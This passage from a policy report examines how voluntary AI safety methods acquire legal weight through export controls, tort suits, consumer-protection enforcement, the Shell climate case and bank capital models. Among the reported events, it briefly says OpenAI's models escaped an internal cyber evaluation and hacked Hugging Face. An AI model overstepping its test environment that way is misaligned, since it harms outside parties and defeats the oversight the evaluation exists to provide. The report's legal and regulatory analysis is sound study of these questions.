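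Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department used a very different power to direct Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two new models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic disabled both models for all customers. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls this the first known American use of export controls of this kind. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) notes that the government did not publish the directive. Anthropic said officials were worried about a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards against misuse for hacking. It described the problem as narrow and said it had received no detailed written support for the government's view.

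The government lifted the controls after less than three weeks. Anthropic attributed the directive to a report that Amazon researchers had found the bypass, according to MLex's *Anthropic says US government lifts export controls on Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026). Fable 5 was to return gradually, and the government had cleared Mythos 5 for release to US organisations.

On 26 June, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of trusted partners, at the government's request. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news" and said the company had planned an open launch. By 8 July the administration had reportedly approved a broad release. In early August officials reportedly finished the voluntary framework, but they declined to publish it.

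### Is it a licence?

Adam Conner, of the left-leaning Center for American Progress, argues in the Center's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) that these events amount to licensing in practice. He writes that no single step created a licensing system, but the administration now sets the standards, influences who gets early access, and decides when a company may release a model. He argues that after what happened to Anthropic, other developers would regard a government request as a threat. In *The Many Open Questions* (2026), an October article for the legal publication Lawfare, Conner adds that outsiders still don't know which models the framework covers, who may read it, or whether it stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments.

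At least one think tank on the political right shares this view with the administration's usual opponents. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) argued in June that the order had really established an involuntary system of preapproval.

Defenders of the order can point to Section 3(c), which states that nothing in the section authorises a mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement for AI models. The Congressional Research Service likewise describes the order as voluntary and short of formal licensing. A licensing requirement would make it illegal to release a covered model without permission, and the order contains no such rule. The action against Anthropic relied on separate export powers, concerned a specific security problem and ended quickly. Conner himself accepts that the action may have been legitimate and that another administration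 might have done the same.

But the disclaimer offers developers little protection. It rules out reading a licensing power into that section, yet section 5 leaves every department's existing legal powers intact, including the power to control exports. Under section 5, the order also creates no rights enforceable in court, so a developer that felt compelled to submit a model couldn't sue the government for ignoring section 3(c). It could still challenge an export directive on other legal grounds.

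For the leading American developers, early access has probably become an obligation in practice. The evidence is that one company lost access to its own market and, two weeks later, OpenAI agreed to delay a launch, though it may also have had safety reasons. Calling this a licence would be less accurate, because a licensing law would normally specify who must apply, what they must show and how they can appeal. Here developers have the burden of seeking approval without those protections.

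The secrecy also limits how useful the arrangement is for risk assessment. A developer that doesn't know the threshold can't plan its safeguards around it, and outsiders can't tell whether the government treats competing companies alike. There are still good reasons to keep some cyber tests classified, since a published test could help attackers, and developers could easily train a model to pass it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. It proposes that federally funded research centres assess the evaluation standards, and that NIST publish criteria for choosing trusted partners. Both changes would leave the cyber tests classified and the final decision with the government.

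## How do courts and consumer regulators use voluntary methods?

A court can give weight to a voluntary method even if no statute, treaty or contract mentions it. This usually happens after an accident, when the victim's lawyers use the method to show what the company ought to have done. Consumer regulators more often check whether what a company told the public about its precautions was true.

### Duty, breach and custom

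Someone who sues for negligence must prove that the defendant owed them a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused their harm. Suppose again that criminals use a model to attack a hospital, and that the developer never tested the model for dangerous cyber capability. A voluntary method would matter mainly in deciding whether the developer breached its duty. The hospital's lawyers could call an expert to testify that NIST advises testing before deployment and that other developers run such tests. The developer could reply that the method is optional, that it was meant for other kinds of company, or that it didn't exist when the model came out.

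Duty and causation would be harder for the hospital to prove. It had no dealings with the developer, and criminals carried out the attack. It would also have to show that the test would have revealed the danger and that the developer would have acted on the result. The hospital might argue that the developer took on a duty by announcing a safety programme. But *An Initial Assessment of Standards in Technology Tort Litigation* (Hurwitz and Lu, 2026), a survey of reported American decisions, found that courts typically want proof that somebody relied on such a programme or that it increased the risk. The hospital would struggle to show reliance if it had never heard of the programme.

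The classic case on industry practice is *The T.J. Hooper* (1932). Two tugs lost the coal barges they were towing in a storm off New Jersey. Without working radio receivers, their crews missed the weather reports that would have sent them into harbour. Tug owners did not generally supply radios at the time, but Judge Learned Hand held these owners liable. He wrote that a whole trade may have "unduly lagged in the adoption of new and available devices". Custom is therefore evidence of what care requires, but the court makes the final decision. A developer could be held liable even if none of its rivals ran the cyber test, and even if it had fully followed NIST's framework.

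Medicine is the main exception, because courts largely let doctors' customary practice define the care a patient is owed. Hurwitz and Lu doubt that AI developers will get the same treatment, since AI engineering is not a licensed, self-regulating profession.

In the technology cases that Hurwitz and Lu surveyed, defendants almost never won because they had complied with a standard, and rarely lost only because they hadn't. The parties often fought over whether the jury should hear about the standard at all. Judges asked whether the standard applied to the type of company and risk in the case, and whether the expert had explained how it applied. Some courts also admitted standards published after the product's release as evidence that a precaution had been feasible earlier.

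A company's own rules can count against it too. In *Commonwealth v. Angelo Todesca Corp.* (2006), a truck without a working reversing alarm killed a police officer. The highest court in Massachusetts allowed the jury to consider that the company's safety policy called for an alarm. Rulings like this give lawyers a reason to recommend vague policies. But a developer with no policy on cyber testing could still be held liable, because the hospital's expert could point to the policies of the developer's competitors.

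### Putting numbers on care

In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a case about a barge that broke loose while its attendant was ashore, Hand expressed reasonable care as a formula. A defendant is careless if it fails to take a precaution whose burden (B) is less than the probability of harm (P) multiplied by the loss (L):

B < P × L

Most precautions only reduce a risk, so the right comparison is between their cost and the expected harm they would prevent. Here is the calculation for the skipped cyber test, with invented figures:

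| | If an attack is likelier | If an attack is less likely |
|---|---|---|
| Average cost of the test, the delay and any safeguards it leads to | $2 million | $2 million |
| Chance of an attack without the test | 1% | 0.5% |
| Share of that risk the test and safeguards would remove | 30% | 30% |
| Loss if an attack happens | $1 billion | $1 billion |
| Expected harm prevented | $3 million | $1.5 million |
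| Was it careless to skip the test? | Yes | No |

The answer depends on whether the chance of an attack is 1% or 0.5%, and nobody has the data to tell which. The hospital's lawyers would probably look for an estimate in the developer's own risk assessments. Voluntary methods are more helpful on cost, because the developer will struggle to argue that the test was too expensive if several competitors already run it.

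Juries rarely do this arithmetic. Judges usually just tell them to consider what a reasonably careful person or company would have done. The formula still helps show which facts matter, and why it is hard to justify skipping a cheap test for a catastrophic risk.

### Defective products and punitive damages

A plaintiff who sues under strict product liability must prove that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the company was careless. Voluntary standards are less obviously relevant here, because they mostly concern how a careful company behaves.

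Pennsylvania courts exclude evidence that a product complied with industry or government standards. In *Sullivan v. Werner Co.* (2021), a carpenter had fallen through a mobile scaffold and won $2.5 million. The trial judge had not let the manufacturer show that the scaffold met such standards. An appeal court upheld that decision, and the state's Supreme Court agreed in 2023. The argument for this rule is that a jury might excuse a dangerous design just because it was common. Most states admit evidence of compliance because it can help a jury judge whether a safer design was practical. California, where many of the suits against AI companies are pending, takes a middle position. Under *Kim v. Toyota* (2018), industry practice can be relevant to whether a design balanced risks and benefits sensibly, but a manufacturer can't use it simply to show that it behaved reasonably.

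Courts award punitive damages on top of compensation to punish especially bad conduct. Following a recognised method usually helps a defendant argue against them, since it suggests good faith. In *Flax v. DaimlerChrysler* (2008), however, Tennessee's Supreme Court upheld punitive damages against the manufacturer of a minivan whose seats met the federal standard, because the company knew the seats could collapse backwards in a crash and had not warned its customers.

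A developer could be in a similar position if it ran the cyber test, got an alarming result and released the model anyway. Its careful record of the assessment might be the best evidence against it. Not testing for a well-known danger would still be unwise, though some companies may think it safer. Failing to look for the danger can itself be careless, and a jury may suspect that the company didn't want to know.

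### Is NIST's framework already the standard of care?

Fryc claims that courts already use frameworks like NIST's to define the standard of care, even in states without an AI law, but the decisions cited don't support so strong a claim. One concerns a school playground injury and another a lawsuit against a cruise line, and both predate NIST's framework by more than ten years. Fryc also cites an AI case, *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, but only as an example of people suing over a chatbot as a defective product.

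As of early December 2026, no reported decision appears to have applied NIST's framework as the standard of care. One of the many unpublished trial court orders could have done so, but lawyers on one side or the other would probably have publicised it. Hurwitz and Lu observed in 2026 that courts had adopted few of the AI standards then available.

Fryc's claim is more convincing as a prediction. Jurors can't easily judge how a company trained and tested a model, and an expert witness can work from a recognisable government document. However, NIST lets users choose which parts of its framework to apply, so both sides may be able to cite it. The developer would produce its policies and meeting notes, and the plaintiff would reply that none of them dealt with the danger that caused the harm. Fryc also suggests that following NIST's or ISO's standards can be decisive in most strict liability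 cases, which is hard to reconcile with the decisions Hurwitz and Lu surveyed. A legislature can give compliance more weight by creating a safe harbour, but without one, NIST's framework will probably be one piece of evidence among several.

### What the chatbot suits argue

The best-known AI injury cases concern suicides. Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, which makes the companion chatbot Character.AI, after her 14-year-old son died. She also sued Google, where the founders of Character Technologies had developed an earlier chatbot. Her lawyers alleged that Google had refused to release that chatbot because it fell short of Google's own safety and fairness standards. If true, this would suggest that people involved knew about the risks well before Character.AI reached the public.

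In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let most of Garcia's claims proceed and declined, at that stage, to rule that the chatbot's output was protected speech. According to Bloomberg Law's *Trump’s Order Can’t Stop Courts from Shaping AI Accountability*, the court also treated Character.AI as a product, which opened the way to strict liability. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided what the safety standards proved. Hurwitz and Lu note that early settlements like this slow the development of precedent, though they may lead companies to change their products.

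The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died in April 2025, sued OpenAI that August. They allege that OpenAI had technology to block requests for copyrighted material but chose not to use it for conversations about self-harm (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*, 2025). In terms of Hand's formula, they are arguing that the burden of the precaution would have been low because OpenAI already had the technology.

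The family's lawyers also rely on OpenAI's published rules for its models. Edelson PC's *First Amended Complaint* alleges that OpenAI once told ChatGPT to refuse to discuss self-harm, but later told it to keep such conversations going. The lawyers argue that the older rule shows OpenAI recognised the danger and knew of a safer alternative. There is a reasonable case for the later rule, because a chatbot that abruptly refuses to talk may leave a suicidal person more isolated. The rule change alone doesn't establish which approach protects people better, so a court would need other evidence.

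OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused Raine's death. It told the court that the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times and that he had shown serious risk factors for years before using it, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025). This defence concerns causation, so it could succeed even if a jury thought the safeguards were poor.

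A California judge agreed in early 2026 to coordinate 12 wrongful death suits against OpenAI and paused them until a trial judge took over (MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026)). Raine's case was on the list before the Superior Court of California (2026). In April a federal judge refused to dismiss or pause a separate case about a man who killed his mother and himself, but that ruling was about the overlap with the state cases (Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026)). None of these rulings decided whether a developer's safety documents set the standard of care.

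Plaintiffs in newer suits are testing other theories. Tech Justice Law Project's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) includes a claim for negligent undertaking, the theory that someone who takes on the job of protecting others must do it carefully. A ChatGPT user has a better chance than the imaginary hospital of showing that they relied on a company's promises, but would still need evidence that they knew about those promises.

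### When a broken safety promise is deceptive

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer regulator, can act against "unfair or deceptive" business practices, and it doesn't need an accident to bring a deception case. A statement is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choices, even if the company didn't intend to. If a developer announces that it tests every model for dangerous cyber capability and then skips a model, the announcement could be deceptive even though no law required the test.

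The FTC, for example, sued the hotel group Wyndham after hackers broke into its systems three times in 2008 and 2009 and stole payment card details belonging to more than 619,000 customers. Wyndham's privacy policy had said that it protected customers' information with "industry standard practices". The FTC alleged that this was deceptive because some hotels stored card details unencrypted and used easily guessed passwords. It also alleged that the poor security was unfair in itself.

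The appeal ruling in *FTC v. Wyndham* (2015) dealt only with unfairness. A practice is unfair if it is likely to cause substantial harm that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that its benefits don't outweigh. This test is much like Hand's formula. Wyndham argued that it had no fair warning of what security the law required. The court disagreed, partly because it thought the FTC's voluntary 2007 guide to data security could have helped Wyndham see that its practices might be unlawful.

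Wyndham settled later that year. The settlement required it, for 20 years, to maintain a security programme and have its handling of card data audited annually against the card industry's own standard. The FTC usually can't fine a company for a first deceptive statement, but it can seek heavy penalties if the company breaks an order like this one. A settlement can therefore make a voluntary standard binding on a single company.

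Deception law could apply to promises that state AI laws don't cover. OpenAI keeps some of its more ambitious commitments in its voluntary Preparedness Framework, and a regulator could ask whether the company's public statements about them were true. But the regulator would have to show that the promise mattered to consumers. Someone who uses a chatbot for recipes may not care about cyber testing, whereas a business that gives the model access to its computer systems probably would. Deception law, like SB 53, is of little use against vague promises.

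The FTC is examining AI safety practices more closely. In September 2025 it ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Character Technologies, to explain how they test and monitor chatbots used by children. Lennett (2025), in *FTC Opens Inquiry Into AI Chatbots and Their Impact on Children*, notes that such orders support a general study and need not lead to enforcement. In October 2026 the agency confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations of consumer protection law (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, 2026). It reportedly wanted documents about safety incidents and safeguards, and later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. The documents could let the FTC compare what the companies promised with what they did, but it had not publicly accused either of deception.

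State attorneys general enforce similar consumer laws, and many of them can seek penalties for a first violation. Several states subpoenaed OpenAI in June over the safety of ChatGPT's users (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI hit with multistate probe into possible user harm*). On 3 August, after OpenAI's models had hacked Hugging Face, 15 attorneys general told the company's chief executive in a letter that OpenAI might have violated consumer protection and data privacy laws (Iowa Attorney General, 2026). They also told the company to preserve its records, including its policies for keeping evaluations safe and any internal complaints about them.

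The letter does not identify a published promise that OpenAI broke, so it is not yet an example of a deception claim. An unfairness claim would fit the facts better, since Hugging Face could do little to avoid the attack. But the attorneys general would have to show that their consumer laws protect a company like Hugging Face. The records they asked OpenAI to keep might also reveal statements that turned out to be false.

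The attorneys general also asked OpenAI to stop running internal evaluations that prompt its models to attempt advanced cyberattacks until it could show they were under control. Their concern was understandable because the escape had happened during such an evaluation. But developers need these tests to find out whether a model has crossed a cyber threshold, and the EU's code expects signatories to assess that risk. A long halt could leave OpenAI knowing less about its models, unless it also stopped developing them. The letter had no legal force of its own. A request for outside checks on the test environment might have dealt with the danger with less disruption.

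### How Dutch courts used soft law against Shell

Dutch courts have gone further than American ones in building a duty of care from voluntary texts. In *Milieudefensie v. Shell*, environmental groups asked a court to order Shell to cut its emissions, relying on a Dutch Civil Code provision that makes it unlawful to breach unwritten standards of proper social conduct. Unlike plaintiffs in a typical American negligence suit, the groups sought to prevent future harm, so they did not need to wait for a particular disaster.

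In 2021 the district court in The Hague interpreted this standard using the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which are not legally binding. The court called them an authoritative and internationally endorsed "soft law" instrument (quoted in Verfassungsblog, 2021). It concluded that Shell had its own responsibility to respect human rights and could not wait for governments to act. It ordered Shell to cut its group's net emissions to 45% below 2019 levels by the end of 2030. The order included emissions from customers burning Shell's fuels, which the company had to make its best efforts to reduce.

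The Hague Court of Appeal (2024) agreed that companies like Shell could have a duty to help limit climate change. It cited UN principles and OECD guidelines, both of which Shell had endorsed, and other voluntary texts, including ISO's guidelines on reaching net zero emissions. But it cancelled the order requiring Shell to cut emissions by 45%. According to a summary by FRA, the EU's human rights agency, *Shell Plc and Stichting Milieu en Mens v Vereniging Milieudefensie and others* (2024), Shell already planned to cut emissions from its own operations by 48% from their 2019 level, so the court saw no threatened breach there. For customers' emissions, the court found no basis for imposing a specific percentage on Shell. It also thought that if Shell sold less fuel, other suppliers would take its place.

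The Dutch Supreme Court then heard the case in May 2026. Milieudefensie's lawyer argued that the appeal court had used a broad range of sources to establish a duty, but had looked only for scientific consensus on an exact figure when deciding what the duty required (Milieudefensie, 2026). Shell (2026) replied that the groups were effectively asking judges to design climate policy. The case was still pending in mid-October, according to Donovan's *Big Oil on Trial* (2026), published on a website critical of Shell. Milieudefensie has started a second case against Shell over its development of new oil and gas fields.

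The appeal ruling suggests that voluntary texts can help establish a duty without settling how much a company must do. A Dutch court might conclude from HUDERIA, NIST's framework and developers' own policies that a careful developer assesses cyber risk. But those texts have no common capability limit, so the court could well refuse to choose one.

A developer might also borrow the substitution argument that withholding a dangerous model would achieve nothing because a rival would soon release a similar one. This argument is weaker for frontier AI than for oil because few companies can build the most capable models, and even a delay of several months could give hospitals and software makers time to fix the flaws that such a model would find.

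## What happened when banks' risk models and credit ratings became legal measures?

Bank regulators, unlike the Dutch appeal judges in the Shell case, had to set a number for how much capital banks should hold against their loans. From 2007 they let large European banks calculate much of that capital requirement with their own risk models. The banks reported their estimates for each loan, so economists could later compare them with what borrowers did.

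### From management tool to legal requirement

A bank's capital is roughly the money its shareholders have put in, plus the profits it has kept. Capital absorbs losses before they reach depositors or taxpayers. Banks tend to want less capital than is good for everyone else, because deposit insurance and the prospect of a bailout let them borrow cheaply instead.

The Basel Committee, a group of central banks and bank supervisors, has published common capital rules, known as the Basel accords, since 1988. The accords bind banks only through national law. The Committee's *An Explanatory Note on the Basel II IRB Risk Weight Functions* (2005) describes the second accord, Basel II, as a basis for national rulemaking.

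The first accord sorted assets into a few groups and gave each a risk weight, the percentage of an asset's value used to calculate required capital. Banks needed capital equal to 8% of the weighted total. Ordinary corporate loans had a weight of 100%, so a loan of €100 million required €8 million of capital whether the borrower was financially sound or close to bankruptcy. Weaker borrowers paid more interest, so the rule made risky lending more attractive.

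By the 1990s large banks were building statistical models to price loans and limit their exposure, though no law required it. In 1996 the Basel Committee agreed that banks could use such models to calculate the capital required for their trading. Basel II, agreed in 2004, extended this approach to loans, and the European Union's *Directive 2006/48/EC* (2006) put it into law.

A bank needed its supervisor's approval for each model it wanted to use to help calculate how much capital the law required it to hold. It also had to show that it had used the model in its own business for at least three years, which should have kept out models built only to please the regulator. Once a model was approved, estimates that had previously only helped managers run the bank also cost or saved it money by raising or lowering its required capital.

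### What half a percentage point is worth

The most important estimate is the probability of default, the chance that a borrower will fail to meet its obligations within a year. In the simpler version of the Basel II approach, the bank estimates only this figure for a corporate loan. Regulators supply the others, including an assumption that the bank loses 45% of the loan if the borrower defaults.

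The formula estimates how many such borrowers would default in a year so bad that it should come only once in a thousand. It requires capital for the losses in that year beyond those of an average year, with an adjustment for how long the loan lasts. Here is the calculation for a €100 million loan to a large company, with two and a half years to run (figures rounded):

| Step | Estimated default probability of 1% | Estimated default probability of 0.5% |
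|---|---|---|
| Share of such borrowers defaulting in the very bad year | 14.0% | 9.8% |
| Loss that year, at 45% of each defaulted loan | 6.3% | 4.4% |
| Loss left after subtracting an average year's | 5.9% | 4.2% |
| Adjustment for the loan's length | × 1.26 | × 1.33 |
| Required capital | €7.39 million | €5.57 million |
| Risk weight | 92.32% | 69.61% |

The risk weights match those in the Basel Committee's illustrative table. Required capital is €100 million multiplied by the risk weight and then by 8%. Halving the estimate therefore reduces the bank's required capital by about €1.8 million, or roughly a quarter, even if the borrower has not changed.

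The same half-point cut, from 2% to 1.5%, would save only about €0.7 million, because the formula is steepest for the safest borrowers. A bank that wants to save capital therefore gains most by being optimistic about companies that already look safe. A supervisor can't detect this optimism from a single loan. The borrower probably won't default that year whether its true chance of default is 1% or 0.5%, so the error shows up only across many loans.

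### German loans under two sets of rules

*The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2021) covers enough loans to look for such errors, using the German central bank's register of loans of at least €1.5 million for 2008 to 2012. Only 45 of the 1,603 banks in the sample adopted the model-based approach, but these were the biggest and made about half of the loans.

The 45 banks switched to model-based capital requirements gradually, because supervisors approved the models one group of loans at a time. For several years, each bank had some loans whose required capital depended on its estimates and others whose required capital came from fixed weights, and it had to report default probabilities for both. If poor models or an unexpected recession were the only problems, the estimates should have been too low in both groups.

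| Average across the 45 banks, 2008–2012 | Loans where the estimate affected capital | Loans where it did not |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated default probability | 1.8% | 2.6% |
| Actual default rate | 2.6% | 2.2% |
| Interest rate charged | 8.8% | 7.9% |

The banks had underestimated defaults only where a low estimate saved them capital. The two groups contained different borrowers, so Behn and colleagues also compared estimates for companies that borrowed from two of these banks in the same year, one under each set of rules. Both banks were estimating the same company's chance of default, but the estimates that affected capital were 22% to 29% lower. For a typical borrower, this difference reduced required capital by 12.5% to 17.5%.

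The bias was also largest where the formula let it reduce required capital the most. In the quarter of loans with the lowest estimates, banks predicted that an average of 0.06% of borrowers would default, and 0.53% did. Banks with less capital to spare reported lower default probabilities for the same companies than better-capitalised banks did. By a rough calculation, using actual default rates would have raised the capital required for the unsecured part of these loans by €34.7 billion, or 76%.

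It is harder to tell whether anybody did this deliberately. The higher interest rates suggest that lenders knew which loans were risky, but Behn and colleagues had to infer the rates and could do so for only a small part of the sample. A more innocent explanation is that each bank won business from the companies its model was too optimistic about, because it could offer them the cheapest loans. The bias was concentrated in loans made after the new rules took effect, and banks did not lower their risk estimates for existing borrowers when the rules began to apply to those loans. That fits the innocent explanation, but it also fits banks avoiding changes that a supervisor would notice. Behn and colleagues do not accuse the banks of fraud. Whatever the reason, the banks had less capital to absorb losses than the regulators had intended.

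### Different banks, same loan

Plosser and Santos (2014), in *Banks’ Incentives and the Quality of Internal Risk Models*, compared the risk estimates that 15 large banks reported to US regulators between 2010 and 2013 for 14,870 syndicated loans, each made jointly by several banks to one borrower. They measured how far each bank's estimate was from the median for that loan. One bank's default probabilities were on average 25% below the median, while another's were 69% above it.

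Banks with weaker capital tended to report lower risk. The default probabilities reported by a poorly and a well capitalised bank could differ by as much as a percentage point, enough to change the risk-weighted value of a typical loan by about a third. The link was stronger for privately owned borrowers, where there is less public information to check a bank's estimates against. Weakly capitalised banks' estimates were also worse at explaining the interest rates on the loans, so those banks had apparently set their rates using information they left out of their reported risks.

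Plosser and Santos measured how much the banks' estimates disagreed, but did not test which bank had predicted defaults correctly. Some of the banks were still in a trial period, when their estimates did not yet affect required capital. These banks already had reason to prefer models that would lower their required capital later, but the incentive was less immediate than in Germany.

An earlier study, *Are Banks' Internal Risk Parameters Consistent?* (Firestone and Rezende, 2013), found that differences among nine large US banks were less systematic. The banks' risk estimates for the same loans differed substantially, but only a few banks gave consistently high or low default probabilities. Random disagreement matters less for the safety of the banking system than a general bias towards low estimates, because random errors partly cancel out.

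The Basel Committee's own comparison, *Regulatory consistency of risk-weighted assets in the banking book* (2013), used data from more than 100 major banks and asked 32 of them to assess the same governments, banks and companies. Average risk weights varied considerably between banks. Up to three-quarters of the variation came from differences in what banks owned, as it should under a risk-based rule. The rest came from differences in the practices of banks and their supervisors.

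To show how much this mattered, the Committee assumed every bank had a capital ratio of 10% and recalculated each ratio using the group's typical estimates. Most ratios stayed within one percentage point of 10%, but a few moved by as much as two. Investors could therefore use most banks' reported ratios as a rough guide, but would have had trouble telling which banks were the exceptions.

### Trading losses and JPMorgan's new model

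Banks measure their trading risk with value at risk (VaR), a loss they should rarely exceed. At the 99% level, a bank with an accurate model should lose more than its VaR on about one trading day in a hundred, or 0.63 days in a normal quarter. Regulators set the capital requirement by multiplying ten-day VaR by at least three.

Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng (2017), in *The Strategic Under-Reporting of Bank Risk*, counted the days on which losses at large American, Canadian and European banks exceeded the banks' value-at-risk (VaR) estimates between 2002 and 2013. Across 497 quarterly observations, they found an average of 0.54 such days per quarter, close to what accurate models would produce. But the average was only 0.09 in the calm years before 2007, and 1.52 from 2007 to 2009. Markets were so turbulent in the crisis that even honestly built models would have failed, so these averages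 alone don't show that banks were hiding risk.

The stronger evidence is that after a large fall in a bank's equity (one standard deviation), its losses exceeded its VaR estimate on 1.17 more days in the next quarter. This estimate controls for lasting differences between banks and for shocks common to all of them. The effect was stronger when the whole financial system was under stress, when supervisors most need accurate figures.

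Begley and colleagues also used a quirk in the penalties. Regulators count a bank's exceptions, the times its losses exceeded its VaR, over the past year. Up to four exceptions bring no penalty, five or more lead to closer scrutiny and a higher multiplier, and ten or more raise the multiplier to four. A bank that has just reached five already faces some of these penalties, so it has less to lose from another bad estimate. Banks just over the line had almost five times as many exceptions in the following quarter as banks just under it. It is hard to see why model quality would change so sharply at that point.

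JPMorgan's loss in 2012 shows how a change of model can hide a growing risk. In January its Chief Investment Office, which invested the bank's spare deposits, exceeded its VaR limit. The bank then introduced a new model that roughly halved the office's reported VaR and brought it back within the limit. JPMorgan's own investigation later found that the model depended on spreadsheets that staff updated by hand, and that an error in one of them understated market volatility.

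JPMorgan's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, disclosed the change of model on the same May call in which he revealed the trading loss, according to GlobalCapital's *Trust is the first casualty of VaR*. The bank went back to the old model and corrected the office's average VaR for the first quarter from $67 million to $129 million. The losses eventually reached about $6.2 billion.

The office had broken the bank's own limit, not a legal one. But managers had also told the office to reduce its risk-weighted assets, so it had a regulatory reason to want the new model too. The people who approved the model may have sincerely thought the old one was too cautious, but they accepted a hastily built replacement just when its lower figure was most convenient.

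### The case for the models

The German study also contains evidence in the models' favor. The models that supervisors had approved were better than the unapproved ones at distinguishing borrowers who would default from those who wouldn't, even though their estimates of risk were too low. The banks that adopted the approach also increased their lending by about 9% relative to others, particularly to companies that their models rated as safe. Some of those companies presumably put the money to good use, but Behn and colleagues don't claim to have weighed this benefit against the danger of thinner capital.

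Banks can also have legitimate reasons to disagree about a loan's risk. One bank may know a borrower better, or be better at recovering money after a default. *Banking on Disagreement*, by Jin, Kleymenova and colleagues, traces differences over the same loans to banks' models and private information, as well as to their incentives. If all banks had to use one official model, they would all make the same mistakes at the same time. Plosser and Santos add that comparing banks too formally might encourage each to report whatever it expects the others to report.

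Banks don't always choose the model that saves them the most capital. The economist Sizova found that they were slightly more likely to report switching to a trading model that raised their capital requirements, though those models performed worse afterwards.

These are good arguments for letting banks use models to run their business and letting supervisors see the results, but weaker ones for letting a bank's own estimate determine its capital without any limit, because better ranking of risks doesn't help depositors much if the risk estimates are too low overall.

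### Back-testing and the output floor

Regulators have responded by checking estimates more closely and by limiting how much a bank can gain from them. They check by back-testing, which compares past estimates with what happened. The zones for trading models are one example, and they still lead to penalties. Global Trading's *JP Morgan slapped with capital penalty after banks lose $631m* reported that the Federal Reserve made JPMorgan hold billions more in capital after the market turbulence of spring 2025, when US banks' losses exceeded their VaR more often than at any time since 2021. Such a penalty comes only after the losses, so a bank that is short of capital today may be willing to risk one.

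Supervisors can also examine the models themselves. In 2017 the European Central Bank began a review that took about 100 staff and more than 200 on-site examinations. When it finished in 2021, it reported that the review had raised the banks' risk-weighted assets by about €275 billion. This is good evidence that intensive checking can correct low estimates, but the review came more than ten years after banks started using the models.

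The Basel Committee's main limit on the gains is the output floor, which it agreed in 2017. A bank using models must also calculate its risk-weighted assets with the standard weights, and the total it uses can't be less than 72.5% of the result. If a bank made only loans like the one in the example, with a standard weight of 100%, the floor would be €5.8 million of capital for each €100 million lent. At an estimated default probability of 1%, the bank would need €7.39 million, which is above the floor. At 0.5%, the requirement from its model would be about €0.2 million below the floor. The bank would have to make up the difference, and lowering the estimate further would save it nothing.

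Basel II already had a temporary floor, which in the first year kept requirements for banks using the simpler approach from falling below 95% of those under the old accord. A permanent floor is open to the original complaint about fixed weights, because a bank whose borrowers really are very safe has to hold more capital than its risks justify and may respond by lending to riskier ones.

Like the rest of the accords, the floor binds banks only where national law requires it. The EU began phasing it in at 50% in January 2025 and plans to reach 72.5% in 2030. Britain has scheduled its start for January 2027, while Canada has paused its increases.

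The United States has proposed going further. Its largest banks already had to meet the higher of two capital requirements, one based on their own models and one on a standard method. In March 2026, regulators proposed to stop using internal models for credit and operational risk (Federal Reserve, *Regulatory Capital Rule*, 2026). The proposal would allow models for trading risk only with supervisors' approval and only on trading desks where the models were robust enough (Simpson Thacher, 2026). The Federal Reserve was preparing to complete the rules at the start of December, according to EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework* (2026). If it does, US law will largely stop using banks' own estimates of credit risk to set required capital.

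### Credit ratings as legal measures

Credit ratings also became legal measures, but the estimates came from outside firms. Agencies such as Moody's had sold their opinions on bonds to investors since the early twentieth century. In 1975 the US Securities and Exchange Commission wrote ratings into its capital rules for brokers, who needed less capital for bonds that a "nationally recognized" agency had rated highly. Rules for money market funds, insurers and banks later used ratings too. The European Union's 2006 directive used them to set risk weights for banks that didn't have their own models.

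To keep the ratings reliable, the Basel Committee suggested that supervisors compare them with actual defaults. About 1% of bonds rated BBB, a middling grade, had historically defaulted within three years. If the rate for an agency's BBB bonds was above 3% two years in a row, supervisors would normally give those bonds a higher risk weight. This test was sensible for corporate bonds, which had decades of default records, but the complex mortgage securities of the 2000s had almost none.

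Rating agencies gave many mortgage securities their highest rating, AAA. The US government's Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission reported in 2011 that Moody's had since downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities it rated AAA in 2006. An unexpected collapse in house prices could explain some of the downgrades, but Griffin and Tang (2012), in *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?*, found signs of leniency before the collapse. They studied 916 collateralised debt obligations, which are bundles of loans or bonds divided into safer and riskier slices. A leading agency had often allowed a larger AAA slice than its own model supported, and the deals with the biggest adjustments later suffered worse downgrades.

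Credit ratings were probably lenient mainly because the sellers of securities paid for them and could take their business elsewhere. The law made this worse by creating buyers who needed the AAA label to satisfy a rule and had less reason to ask whether it was accurate. The evidence doesn't clearly separate the effects of these two causes.

Section 939A of the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 required federal agencies to remove references to credit ratings from their rules and substitute other standards of creditworthiness. Bank regulators replaced the ratings with formulas, country classifications and the banks' own analysis. But substitutes were hard to find, and when the Federal Reserve bought corporate bonds during the 2020 emergency, it used ratings to decide which ones qualified. The EU still uses ratings in its capital rules.

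Ratings do have one advantage over a bank's own model, which is that the supervisor can check the model against them. In the German data, the banks' bias was smaller for the few borrowers that had an outside rating. Banks may have been reluctant to report a figure that clearly differed from a rating anyone could see.

### Guidance that examiners enforced

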